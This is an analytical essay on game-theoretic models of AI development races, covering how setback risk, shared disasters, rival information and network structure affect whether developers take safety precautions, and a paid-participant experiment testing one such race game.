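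Pham and colleagues explicitly assume in their game that only the winner's system is important enough to cause a disaster, so a company that finishes behind keeps its income however often it skipped precautions. Exempting the loser makes sense if the danger lies in the final product, but less sense in a long race, where both developers earn their income from intermediate products that are equally unsafe.

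The advice to encourage risk-taking, like the innovation zone in short races, depends on averaging payoffs per round. If payoffs are totalled over the whole race instead, developers earn more when all of them play Safe once the risk of a setback reaches 0.25, rather than 0.50, because careless developers' income stops a third sooner. A real market would presumably continue after the race, but then it would matter who controls it, and the model does not cover that period.

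In the formulas, a race is "short" when the prize per step is large compared with the income from each round, and "long" when it is small, however much time the race takes. If the prize in the million-step race were 10,000 times larger, the thresholds would go back to those of the 100-step race. A laboratory that expects to dominate the world economy in twenty years is therefore in a short race, while a company that sells a slightly better marketing tool every spring is in a long one. Both kinds probably exist among the hundreds of AI races that some of the model's creators described in The Conversation. Two developers might even see the same race differently, with one working for this year's sales and the other for the prize.

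### Who gets the prize after a failure

In the original short race, All-Unsafe remained an equilibrium up to a setback risk of 0.99. This is because a careless leader's failure destroys the prize, so a careful rival who finishes later gets nothing.

Suppose instead that the prize goes to whoever survives. A careful developer with a careless rival now wins the full prize with probability p, after 100 rounds, so it averages 100p per round on top of its 0.6. A careless developer with a careless rival also gains from the new rule. If their setbacks are independent, it gets half the prize when both survive and all of it when only the rival fails. This averages 75(1 − p²) per round, plus 2(1 − p) in round income. Precautions are the better answer to a careless rival when

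0.6 + 100p > 75(1 − p²) + 2(1 − p),

or when p is above about 0.54. The other thresholds follow in the same way:

| What changes at the threshold | Prize lost when the leader fails | Survivor takes the prize |
|---|---|---|
| All-Safe pays developers more than all-Unsafe | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| All-Safe becomes an equilibrium | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Safe becomes risk-dominant | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| All-Unsafe stops being an equilibrium | 0.99 | 0.54 |

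The second threshold doesn't move, because when both developers are careful, neither has a rival's failure to wait for. The last threshold moves so far that the order of the thresholds changes. Between 0.54 and 0.67, neither all-Safe nor all-Unsafe is an equilibrium, and each developer does best by doing the opposite of its rival. At a setback risk of 0.6, a developer with a careful rival earns 61.0 by skipping precautions and 51 by taking them. With a careless rival, it earns 48.8 by skipping them and 60.6 by taking them. If developers imitated one another, slightly more than half would end up taking precautions and waiting for the others to fail, while the others rushed for the prize. Under the original rule, all developers would have skipped precautions at this level of risk.

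All-Safe now needs a higher setback risk before it gives developers a higher payoff than all-Unsafe, because two careless developers lose the prize only if both fail. With this higher threshold, averaging payoffs per round again makes the dilemma zone seem to have almost vanished, but a wide dilemma remains in totals for a single race. On that measure, all-Safe gives the higher payoff from a risk of about 0.07 and becomes risk-dominant at about 0.45, while all-Unsafe stops being an equilibrium at about 0.42.

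These figures assume that careless developers fail independently of each other. Two firms that hurry in the same way, perhaps by using the same untested component, could easily fail together. A careful developer benefits when its competitors all make the same mistakes. If careless firms always failed together, neither would ever inherit the prize from the other, and precautions would become the better response to a careless rival at 0.43 instead of 0.54.

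More competitors weaken the effect, because a careful developer gets the prize only if all the careless ones fail. With independent setbacks, the threshold is about 0.71 for five developers and 0.80 for ten. This is still a big change from the original rule, under which being the only careful developer among five was never worthwhile. But the developer would need investors willing to wait, since it loses money in every round until its rivals fail.

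Which assumption is closer to a real market depends on what the prize is and when the failure comes. If the prize is a patent, or a position that customers cannot easily leave, an accident some years after the launch may hurt the winner without letting a rival take the prize. The slower developer may have run out of money by then. If customers pay by the month and can switch to a similar service in an afternoon, the runner-up is likely to gain most of the business. AI models accessed over the internet seem closer to this second case, at least while several developers offer systems of similar quality.

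An accident may also make customers wary of the whole product, which shrinks the prize left for the survivor. If the accident halves the prize, taking precautions becomes the better response to a careless rival once the risk of a setback reaches about 0.60. If only a tenth of the prize remains, the threshold is about 0.75, still well below 0.99. The original result therefore holds only if an accident leaves almost nothing for a careful rival to win, which is a strong assumption to make about every market.

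Pham and colleagues' game keeps the original rule that a player who trails at the end gets no share of the prize, even when the winner loses it to a setback. The game therefore can't show how players would behave if those who trailed might gain from the winner's setback.

### Developers with unequal numbers of rivals

In Han and colleagues' simulations, every developer is equally likely to race against every other, but some real companies compete in many markets and others in only one or two. *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) places the same two-developer race on networks to test whether this matters. Each developer races separately against each of its neighbours, adds up its earnings, and copies strategies only from neighbours. The only strategies are Always Safe and Always Unsafe.

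Cimpeanu and colleagues first tried a grid on which each developer had exactly four neighbours. The results were nearly the same as when everyone could meet everyone, so limiting the number of rivals had little effect by itself. They then used scale-free networks of 1,000 developers, in which a few hubs have a great many connections and most developers have two or three, with an average of about four. Far fewer developers skipped precautions on these networks in the dilemma zone of the short race. The effect was stronger when a developer's rivals also tended to be rivals of one another. Some of the dilemma remained, and the researchers still recommend regulation for short races.

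The hubs are probably responsible. Suppose the setback risk is 0.5 and a hub runs 30 races at once. If it is careless and its neighbours are careful, it earns about 2,290 per round on average, far more than a neighbour with three races could make. The neighbours copy it, and once they are all careless they match its speed, and its earnings fall to about 1,155. A careful hub surrounded by careful neighbours earns 1,530, so a developer connected to both hubs sees the careful one doing better.

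This explanation requires hubs to earn more because they run more races. Cimpeanu and colleagues tested this by dividing each developer's earnings by its number of neighbours, as though every connection cost something to maintain. The advantage of the scale-free networks then almost disappeared, and the results looked much like those for the grid. Their suggestion that governments might encourage diversity in the network therefore applies only where the best-connected companies are also clearly the richest. The result does not contradict the finding that additional rivals make a race more dangerous, because a hub with 30 neighbours runs 30 races with 30 prizes, whereas all the developers in the N-developer race compete for the same prize.

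The researchers also replaced some developers with "zealots" that always took precautions, starting with the best-connected developers, or hubs. In the dilemma zone of the short race, converting the hubs made the rest of the population much safer, and converting developers with fewer connections added progressively less. When every developer could meet every other, making 10% of them zealots had very little effect. In the long race, making only the largest hub a zealot, one developer in a thousand, was usually enough to make the entire population take precautions, even where developers would have earned more by skipping them.

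This would be an argument for a regulator with limited staff to start with the largest companies. The argument applies poorly to the most advanced AI systems, which only a handful of developers are racing to build. If all of them compete with one another, each has the same number of rivals and none is a hub.

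## Accidents that also hurt the careful developer

In the races described so far, a careful developer kept what it had already earned when a careless rival had an accident. With powerful AI systems, one company's accident might hurt every developer. Governments might shut down the whole industry in response, or the disaster might be so large that no company survives it. This added risk would not necessarily make developers more careful, because a developer that holds back prevents only its own accidents, not those of a rival that goes on racing.

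### Only the added risk deters

Suppose a firm has a business worth $100 million and a rival is already racing to build a new system. The rival's race brings a 20% chance of a disaster that would destroy both firms. If the firm joins the race, the chance rises to 30%, but the firm gains $15 million on average. That average already accounts for the chance that the disaster wipes out the gain too. The firm expects to have $80 million if it stays out and $85 million if it joins, so it joins.

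If the same 30% risk fell only on a firm that chose to race, the firm would be certain to keep its $100 million by staying out. The deterrent would be 30% of $100 million, or $30 million, and the firm would stay out. When the disaster is shared, the firm faces a 20% risk even if it stays out. Racing adds only 10 percentage points, so the deterrent is $10 million.

The rival faces the same choice. If neither firm races, there is no danger and each keeps $100 million. Suppose a firm that races alone gains $30 million but creates a 20% risk of an accident, so that it expects to have $110 million. Racing then pays better whatever the other firm does. Both firms therefore race, and each expects $85 million instead of $100 million, which is another prisoner's dilemma.

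A developer also adds less to the total risk of disaster as its rivals become more dangerous. If accidents are independent, the firm in the example has a 12.5% chance of causing a disaster itself, but this raises the total risk by only 10 points, because 20% of the time the rival's accident would have destroyed both firms anyway. If the rival's race carried an 80% risk, the same 12.5% would add only 2.5 points.

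### Shared disasters in the race model

Han and colleagues tested a shared setback in the supplement to their 2020 paper. A careless developer that has a disaster still loses everything, but its careful rival also loses a fraction γ of its own earnings. The setback is personal when γ = 0, and both developers lose everything when γ = 1.

The conclusions about short races stay the same, because a careful developer with a careless rival has almost nothing to lose. The rival takes the prize, so the careful developer earns 0.6 per round instead of the 51 it would earn with a careful rival. A fully shared disaster reduces the 0.6 to 0.6(1 − p), which moves the risk-dominance threshold of 0.78 by only about 0.002.

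In a long race, developers depend on the income from each round, so a careful one does have something to lose. In the million-step race described earlier, a fully shared disaster raises the threshold at which Always Safe becomes risk-dominant from 0.64 to 0.74, and the threshold for Conditionally Safe from 0.25 to 0.50. Han and colleagues therefore find more Unsafe play. They regard this as an improvement, because imitation no longer keeps developers more careful than is good for their average earnings. They again leave out everyone who isn't a developer, which is a larger omission when disasters spread.

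The result depends on the assumption that the chance of a disaster, p, is the same whether one developer or both skip precautions. A developer whose rival already skips them therefore adds no danger by doing the same. In the long race, that developer earns about 0.6(1 − p) by taking precautions and 2(1 − p) by skipping them, so skipping is the better response for any p below 1. With a personal setback, a risk of 0.70 was enough to make taking precautions the better response.

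If each careless developer instead had its own independent chance p of ruining both, two careless developers would survive together with probability (1 − p)². Precautions would again become the better response to a careless rival at p = 0.70, as with a personal setback. The rival's possible accident reduces the expected payoff of either choice by the same proportion, so only the developer's own risk affects which choice is better. Always Safe would become risk-dominant at a slightly lower p than with personal setbacks, about 0.61 in the long race and 0.71 in the short one, because when both developers are careless, each is now exposed to both accidents. Sharing the loss therefore weakens deterrence mainly when the danger would exist anyway, and less or not at all when each careless developer adds a separate danger.

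### Why knowing a rival's progress can raise the danger

In an older model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), only the winner's system can cause a disaster, but the disaster is equally bad for every team. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

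A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team dislikes seeing a rival win. At e = 1, a rival's safe success is as bad for the team as a disaster. The gain from being first is therefore e, so a team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins and has no reason to take risks.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by 1/µ points. Winning instead of losing is worth se, because the difference matters only if the AI works. The cost is one more point of disaster risk, but only in the races that the team would have won anyway, which is one in n when there are n teams. In the other races, the winner's safety level decides what happens. The gain and the cost balance when

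se/µ = 1/n, or s = µ/(en),

with s staying at 1 whenever the formula gives more than that.

With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the race has a 50% chance of ending in disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, both choose complete safety. With five teams at full enmity, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the risk of disaster rises to 80%. A higher µ makes the race safer because skill matters more relative to haste, so a team gains less by cutting precautions.

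Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams know more, with a result that surprised them. For µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk if it is weak, because it will probably lose anyway and so gives up little by gambling. With two teams and full enmity, a team of capability 0.5 chooses a safety level of only 0.25, while one of capability 2 chooses complete safety. Disasters happen when both teams are fairly weak, so that the better one wins with an unsafe system.

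When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is full. If the leader were very safe, the other team could overtake it by being a little less safe. The leader therefore lowers its safety level until the other team would gain nothing by undercutting it, which with full enmity happens at 0.2. At that level, the other team could win only by taking no precautions, which would make disaster certain. The leader wins, but with an 80% chance of disaster. A leader that was ahead by 1 or more could be completely safe without being overtaken.

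The least informed teams are always the safest in this model, but when enmity is mild and skill matters little, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. Wrong beliefs can be dangerous too. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, a later paper on the same problem, cites research in which a developer that overestimates its rival puts too much into capability. It also cites research in which a developer that learns it is far behind gives up, which lowers the risk. This second result matches the public knowledge case in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a team that is far enough behind gains nothing by cutting its precautions to compete, so the leader can be completely safe. A weak team that knows only its own capability gambles instead. In every case a team chooses its safety level only once, so it can use what it learns only to decide how much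 risk it needs to take.

### Racing at an expected loss

A developer may race even when it expects to be worse off for having won. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, modelled two players that are each able to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work that people do. The first to deploy pays a cost I and wins a prize V if the system is safe, which has probability π. If it is unsafe, both players lose D. When the winner takes everything, the two options are worth:

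- deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- letting the rival deploy: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Deploying first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however terrible the disaster would be. A player that could keep AGI from being deployed at all would want it only if the first line came to more than zero. Players therefore race at an expected loss when

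I/π < V < (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

Tan calls this range the "suicide region". Suppose the prize is worth 50, deployment costs 10, the system is 80% likely to be safe, and a disaster would cost each player 200. Deploying first is worth 40 − 40 − 10 = −10. Letting the rival deploy is worth −40, so the player deploys. Any prize between 12.5 and 62.5 produces such a race. If a disaster would cost each player 400 instead, the range grows to 12.5–112.5, because it takes a larger prize to justify the danger but a prize of 12.5 is still enough to start the race.

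This result follows from assuming that the rival will deploy if the player does not, and that the rival's system would be exactly as dangerous, so deploying first adds no risk. In terms of the opening example, the risk stays at 20% when the firm joins. Safety in the model improves with research time, but a player gains no safety by waiting because the rival deploys at the same moment. If both waited until the system was 95% safe, the first to deploy could expect to gain 27.5 instead of losing 10.

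Tan also allows the players to differ in safety. The advantage of deploying first then becomes

π(self)V − I + D(π(self) − π(rival)).

Tan uses the last term to describe a player that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. If it rates its own system 80% safe and its rival's 70%, a disaster cost of 200 makes going first worth an extra 20. That exceeds the deployment cost of 10, so the player would deploy even if the prize were worthless. If both players think their own system is safer, the fear of disaster speeds up the race.

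The same term can also discourage a player from deploying first, a case the paper does not develop. Suppose that haste makes the player's own system only 70% safe, while its rival's is 80% safe. With a prize of 50, deploying first is still worth 5 more than waiting if a disaster would mean a loss of 200, but 15 less if the loss would be 400. The size of the disaster matters again when deploying first makes one more likely. Tan's prediction that a limited accident, a "warning shot", would not slow the race is therefore weakest where developers think their own haste creates the danger.

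Players also hurry because the winner takes the whole prize. If the follower is guaranteed a share S of the prize, a player deploys first only when V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π). With an equal split, neither player has a reason to hurry. In the numerical example, guaranteeing the follower about 44% would be enough to delay deployment until the two players together could expect to gain from it.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that firms may race for something with a negative expected value, but in its model the danger depends on how firms spend their money. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of what the paper calls doom. Below a critical market size, firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI, but above it they race even though they should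 expect to lose. As in the previous example, this can still be rational if a rival getting there first would be worse.

The result depends on scarcity, since a firm must give up some safety to gain speed. When the same total resources are divided among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers this danger depends on which side of the critical size the market is on. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI safer or more dangerous, depending on the size of the market.

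### How much of the haste comes from sharing the loss

A developer in these models has two reasons to go too fast: it wants to win, and it bears only part of the consequences of its own speed. Gan (2026) tried to measure the two separately in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three laboratories choose how much of their computing power to put into making AI more capable. A laboratory that finishes earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three have at stake.

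Each laboratory discounts the future by 0.25% a month. If all three slowed down together and the prize were unaffected, they would accept another month of delay as long as it lowered the total hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. A laboratory that slows down alone removes only a third as much hazard, so it accepts the delay only if a joint slowdown would lower the hazard by at least 0.75 points. At the speed at which the laboratories race, another month of joint delay would lower the hazard by 8.3 points, yet each laboratory still refuses to slow down. Competition for the prize must account for the rest of their reluctance.

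This is partly a result of how Gan set up the model. He chose the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would put half of their computing power into research, the speed he had assumed. The figures show that bearing a third of the hazard isn't enough to explain such a fast race, not how fast real laboratories would go. Gan also assumed the level of danger, taking the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The same scenario supplied the 18 months that the laboratories take to get from automating AI programming to surpassing human experts in every field.

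With those inputs, a common rule that served the laboratories' joint interest would lengthen the 18 months to 69 and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. Removing the contest first closes more than 90% of this gap in risk. Removing it after each laboratory has been made to count the whole hazard closes less, because a laboratory that bears only a third of the hazard gives every private gain, including the prize, three times as much weight relative to the hazard. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65% of the gap, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. Sharing the loss explains the rest, so it matters a good deal, and more when the danger is lower.

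### When a rival can respond

In Tan's model, a player that holds back has no influence on its rival. Real developers watch one another, and their leaders sometimes say they would slow down if the others did. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered, "I think so." In the opening example, if a firm could get its rival to stop by holding back, it would remove all 30 points of risk instead of 10. It would then hold back, because it would keep $100 million by doing so and could expect only $85 million otherwise.

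*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when personal risk can deter developers. In its model, each of two firms improves its technology until it chooses to stop, and stopping is permanent. Developing the more advanced of the two technologies risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does.

Suppose another month of development would permanently raise a firm's profits by 5% if its rival paused. If that month carries a 3% risk of disaster, the firm will continue whatever its rival does. At 8%, it would prefer to stop, but only if its rival also stops, because stopping while an equally advanced rival continues would lose profits without reducing the danger.

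If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race ends no later than when the risk grows to match the gain in profits. Once one firm stops there, its rival adds all of the remaining risk, so the rival stops too. The firm that stopped first can foresee this. Fudenberg and Koh find that the argument can fail when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. Racing forever can then be an equilibrium, and it ends in certain disaster. The argument can also fail when firms suspect each other of being the kind that never stops.

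Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets firms slow down, pause and start again. Safety research steadily raises the level of capability that is safe, and disaster can happen only while the leading firm is above that level. Suppose that advancing together at full speed would raise both firms' profits by 4% a year, and that safety advances half as fast. Keeping pace with safety would then lower their profit growth by two percentage points a year. If the risk of disaster above the safe level is constant, both firms earn more by keeping pace whenever that risk exceeds 2% a year.

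Firms may race even when both would gain from restraint, because a firm that pulls ahead also takes profits from its rival. Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns, racing and keeping pace, when firms base their choices only on current capabilities and safety. They find that only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, both patterns are equilibria when it is intermediate, and only keeping pace is when it is high. A large shared danger can therefore deter firms from racing, provided that each can see what the other is doing and respond.

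Information about rivals can encourage restraint here, unlike in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because firms can use what they learn to reward it. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes breaking away more attractive. But in *Racing to Ruin*, quicker detection can at first make restraint harder when firms trust each other only moderately, because each firm would rather wait to see its rival stop than stop first. Once detection is fast enough, stopping first becomes worthwhile again.

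## How people and language models respond to setback risk in a race game

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back because each can see what the other does and work out what will follow. Real people may be worse at both. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han therefore had paid volunteers play the two-developer race as a game, and published the results in July 2026 as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. The players saw all of each other's moves, and a setback could hurt only a player who had skipped precautions. A month later, Pham and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, reported how language models played the same game.

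### The rules

Two players each run a company in a technological race. In every round they simultaneously choose Safe or Unsafe, then see each other's choice. Progress and income follow the original race model of Han and colleagues. An Unsafe move advances a player one and a half steps. Each player earns 1 per round if both choose Safe and 2 if both choose Unsafe. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player earns 0.6.

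The race lasts at least five rounds and has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it averages nine rounds. The player who has taken more steps when it ends wins a prize of 100, and if the players tie, they get 50 each. The prize is several times what a player can expect to earn during the race, so this is a short race in the sense used earlier.

Only a player who wins or ties can suffer a setback, which wipes out all of that player's earnings from the race. The probability of a setback is a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe. The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 90% group, a winner who chose Unsafe in three of nine rounds would face a 30% risk.

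### The pull of a small shortcut

In the 90% group, always skipping precautions earns far less on average than always playing Safe. Against a rival who always plays Safe, skipping brings in 121.6 over nine rounds, but the player has only a 10% chance of keeping it, so the average payoff is 12.2. Playing Safe earns 59, which is half the prize plus nine rounds of income.

To win, however, a player needs to be only half a step ahead. Playing Unsafe once and Safe in the other eight rounds earns 2.4 + 8 in income plus the whole prize, or 110.4. One Unsafe round in nine carries a 10% risk of a setback, which leaves 99.4 on average. The rival, who has done nothing wrong, drops from 59 to 8.6. These are the expected totals for a nine-round race at each level of risk:

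| Maximum setback risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Unsafe once against always Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 109.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 103.0 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 99.4 |

Raising the maximum risk from 10% to 90% makes constant carelessness ruinous but takes only about a tenth off the value of a single shortcut. A player who takes one shortcut in nine rounds never faces more than a ninth of the maximum risk. That shortcut would become unattractive only if it alone carried a risk of about 47%. Under the game's rules, each shortcut adds the same amount of risk, whereas in real development skipping one particular test can be worse than skipping ten others. Where risk does build up evenly, a large penalty for constant carelessness does little to deter the first shortcut.

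The rival can take shortcuts too. Suppose both players know that the race will last nine rounds and decide beforehand how many of them to play Unsafe. If each plans one, they tie with an expected payoff of 54 each, but a player who switches to two expects 89. If each plans four, each expects 37.8, and a player who switches to five expects 57.2. At the 90% level, playing one more Unsafe round than the rival keeps raising a player's expected payoff until both play Unsafe in eight of the nine rounds, even though each then expects only 13.4.

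Fernández Domingos and Han analysed the game with four strategies: Always Safe, Always Unsafe, Conditionally Safe, and one that starts Unsafe and then copies the rival's previous move, which Pham and colleagues call Conditional Unsafe. Against Always Safe, Conditional Unsafe plays Unsafe once and Safe from then on, which is the same as the single shortcut. It earns about 97 at the 90% level, averaged over races of different lengths. Always Safe is therefore not an equilibrium in any of the three groups. If players could choose only between Always Safe and Always Unsafe, all-Safe would be an equilibrium whenever the maximum risk exceeded 52%.

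When the setback risk is 10% or 60%, both players start Unsafe in every equilibrium of the four-strategy game. Two Conditional Unsafe players copy each other's opening move and so stay Unsafe for the whole race, as two Always Unsafe players do. When the risk is 90%, the only equilibrium is for both players to use Conditional Safe. They never play Unsafe, and each earns 59. Against a Conditional Safe player, Always Unsafe would earn about 12 and Conditional Unsafe about 47.

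Conditionally Safe does well at this level partly because it avoids the setback risk by losing, as in the long race described earlier. When the risk is this high, a player who skips precautions does better by losing than by winning. Against an Always Unsafe rival, Conditionally Safe finishes half a step behind and earns 16.6 on average, while two Always Unsafe players earn 6.8 each.

The equilibrium at 90% also depends on there being only four strategies, none of which lets a player plan to play Safe for a while and then switch to Unsafe. A player could do this against a Conditionally Safe rival by playing Safe for four rounds and Unsafe from the fifth on. If the race ends after round five, the player wins before the rival can respond, with only an 18% risk of a setback, and expects to earn about 87. If it continues, the rival retaliates but stays half a step behind, and the risk grows with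 each round. In a race of exactly nine rounds, the switch would earn 57.2, slightly less than staying Safe. But one race in five ends after round five, and over all lengths the switch averages about 64, compared with 59 for staying Safe. Waiting until round seven to switch raises the average to about 68. A setback risk of up to 90% therefore keeps two careful players careful only if neither considers switching late.

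### What people chose

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. Of these, 340 finished the experiment, and the main analysis covers 338. Before collecting data, the researchers registered a prediction that people would play Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. The table shows the average share of Unsafe choices from the second round onwards, alongside the prediction that Pham and colleagues report for the evolutionary version of the four-strategy model at its main setting.

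| Maximum setback risk | Participants | Unsafe choices by people | Evolutionary prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 99.2% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 98.0% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 1.9% |

The model predicts that raising the risk of setback from 60% to 90% will turn an almost entirely careless population into an almost entirely careful one. In the experiment, the two groups differed by less than one percentage point, in the opposite direction from the prediction. The published figures imply a margin of error of roughly six points either way, and probably somewhat more because the two players in a pair influenced each other. The experiment could have missed a small effect, but not one close to the size the model predicts.

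People in the 10% group were about eight percentage points more likely to choose Unsafe than people in the 60% and 90% groups. (One figure caption gives the opposite direction, but the averages and regressions agree with the direction given here.) The difference was only just statistically significant in simple comparisons of the groups (corrected p = 0.049), which treat the members of a pair as independent. Regressions that account for the pairing, and for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk, still point to less Unsafe play at 60% and 90%, but the effects are no longer significant.

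People accepted a lot of risk. A winner who played Unsafe at the group's average rate would have faced a 6% chance of losing everything at the lowest risk level, about 33% at the middle level and 51% at the highest. Two players who always played Safe would have shared the prize with no risk.

Participants could have taken the risk into account and still often chosen Unsafe, because doing so could earn more. Suppose a player in the 90% group faces a rival who has a 56% chance of being Unsafe in each of nine rounds, whatever the player does. Playing Safe throughout earns about 7, because the rival is almost certain to finish ahead. The most profitable plan is to be Unsafe in six rounds, which earns about 37 on average despite a 60% risk of a setback for a winner. Against the same rival in the 60% group, the most profitable number of Unsafe rounds is seven. In the 10% group, where rivals were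 Unsafe 64% of the time, it is all nine.

Participants played Unsafe in the equivalent of about five or six of nine rounds. Against such rivals, a purely selfish player would have had good reason to play Unsafe most of the time in all three groups, and raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% would have justified only one fewer Unsafe round. This calculation leaves out how participants reacted to each other. Still, it suggests that a much higher maximum risk might barely change behaviour because a careful player has very little left to lose by taking chances once most rivals do.

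### Rivals, position and attitude to risk

The setback risk explained little of how participants played, and their own attitudes to risk explained almost nothing. Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70. Pham and colleagues reanalysed the data and found a correlation of −0.015 between the riskiness of this choice and Unsafe play, which is effectively zero. People who had picked the riskiest gamble played Unsafe no more often than people who had picked the certain 28 points.

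The rival's last move predicted players' choices better. In a regression that controlled for the player's own last move and position in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 70%. Players whose first move was Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe later.

The link with the rival's last move could mean that people retaliate, that they fear being left behind, or that some pairs were careless from the start. A different, preregistered regression gives each pair its own underlying level of carelessness. In that analysis, the link is less than half as strong and falls just short of statistical significance. The player's own last move becomes the best predictor, with people more likely to go back to Safe after playing Unsafe. Some of what looks like a response to each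 move may therefore be a lasting difference between pairs. But a pair may have become careless because one player provoked the other in the first round, so the second analysis could miss some of the rival's influence.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In the most detailed regression, when both players had just chosen Safe, a player who was one step further behind had about a third higher odds of choosing Unsafe, enough to turn an even chance into about 57%. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance when the regression leaves out the player's opening move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the regression estimates that those further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. A simpler regression that doesn't separate these cases links being ahead, if anything, with slightly more Unsafe play.

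All these figures are difficult to interpret because the experiment did not randomly assign players to be ahead or behind. Players get ahead by being Unsafe, so the leaders include many people who were inclined to be Unsafe anyway. This would tend to hide any effect of falling behind. A cleaner experiment would give a randomly chosen player a head start and record what both players did next. Fernández Domingos and Han describe the findings on rivals and position as exploratory, meaning that they looked for these patterns after the registered predictions had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

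Earlier research on contests also doesn't settle whether those ahead or those behind take more risk. *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* (2024) reports that many theoretical models predict more risk-taking when rewards depend on beating others. Findings about who takes risks are less consistent. The paper cites Taylor's study of mutual fund managers, in which interim reviews led managers who were ahead to take more risk and those who were behind to take less, contrary to the standard theory. The leading company in a race therefore may not be the more careful one, although a company that has fallen behind may gamble because it has little to lose.

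Even the best predictors leave most of the behaviour unexplained. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict people's choices from the rival's last move, the player's own last move, the gap between the players, the maximum risk and the round number. The rival's last move carried nearly half the weight in the model's predictions, but the model scored only 54% on a measure of accuracy where guessing would score 50%.

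### Fitting the evolutionary model to the data

Fernández Domingos and Han nevertheless report that the four-strategy model can reproduce the broad pattern, including the small difference between the two higher levels of risk. They do this by making imitation much less sensitive to earnings. At the model's main setting (β = 2), a player copies someone earning one point more 88% of the time. At the best-fitting setting (β = 0.01), a player copies someone earning 50 points more only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Players also try a strategy at random 5% of the time.

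With so much noise, the model explains little, so its good fit is only weak support for the idea that payoffs selected the strategies people used. If all four strategies were equally common, exactly half of all moves would be Unsafe, whatever the setback risk. Always Safe and Always Unsafe cancel out, as do the mixed encounters between the two strategies that copy, and Conditional Unsafe offsets Conditionally Safe in the rest. The real figures of 56% to 64% are much closer to this even mixture than to the 99.2%, 98.0% and 1.9% that the model predicts when players pay close attention to earnings.

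The model was also not independent of the data it was fitted to. The researchers saw that many participants in the first two groups opened with Unsafe and then responded to their rivals, and the strategy set includes such a rule. The revised model predicted a clearer contrast at low risk, so the researchers added the 10% group. That group did play Unsafe more often, so the revised model passed one modest test, but only its noisy setting produced a difference anywhere near the observed size.

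The failed predictions are arguably weak evidence against evolutionary theory, because it describes how people play after seeing many others succeed and fail. Each participant here played one race, and setbacks came only at the end, too late to learn from. Experience can change play considerably. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that when cooperation could not be an equilibrium, it declined to a low level as people gained experience. With more races, participants in the 90% group might have become more careful after a few losses, or discovered the small shortcut. For companies in a single decisive race, though, inexperienced players may be the more relevant comparison.

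### How much the experiment can support

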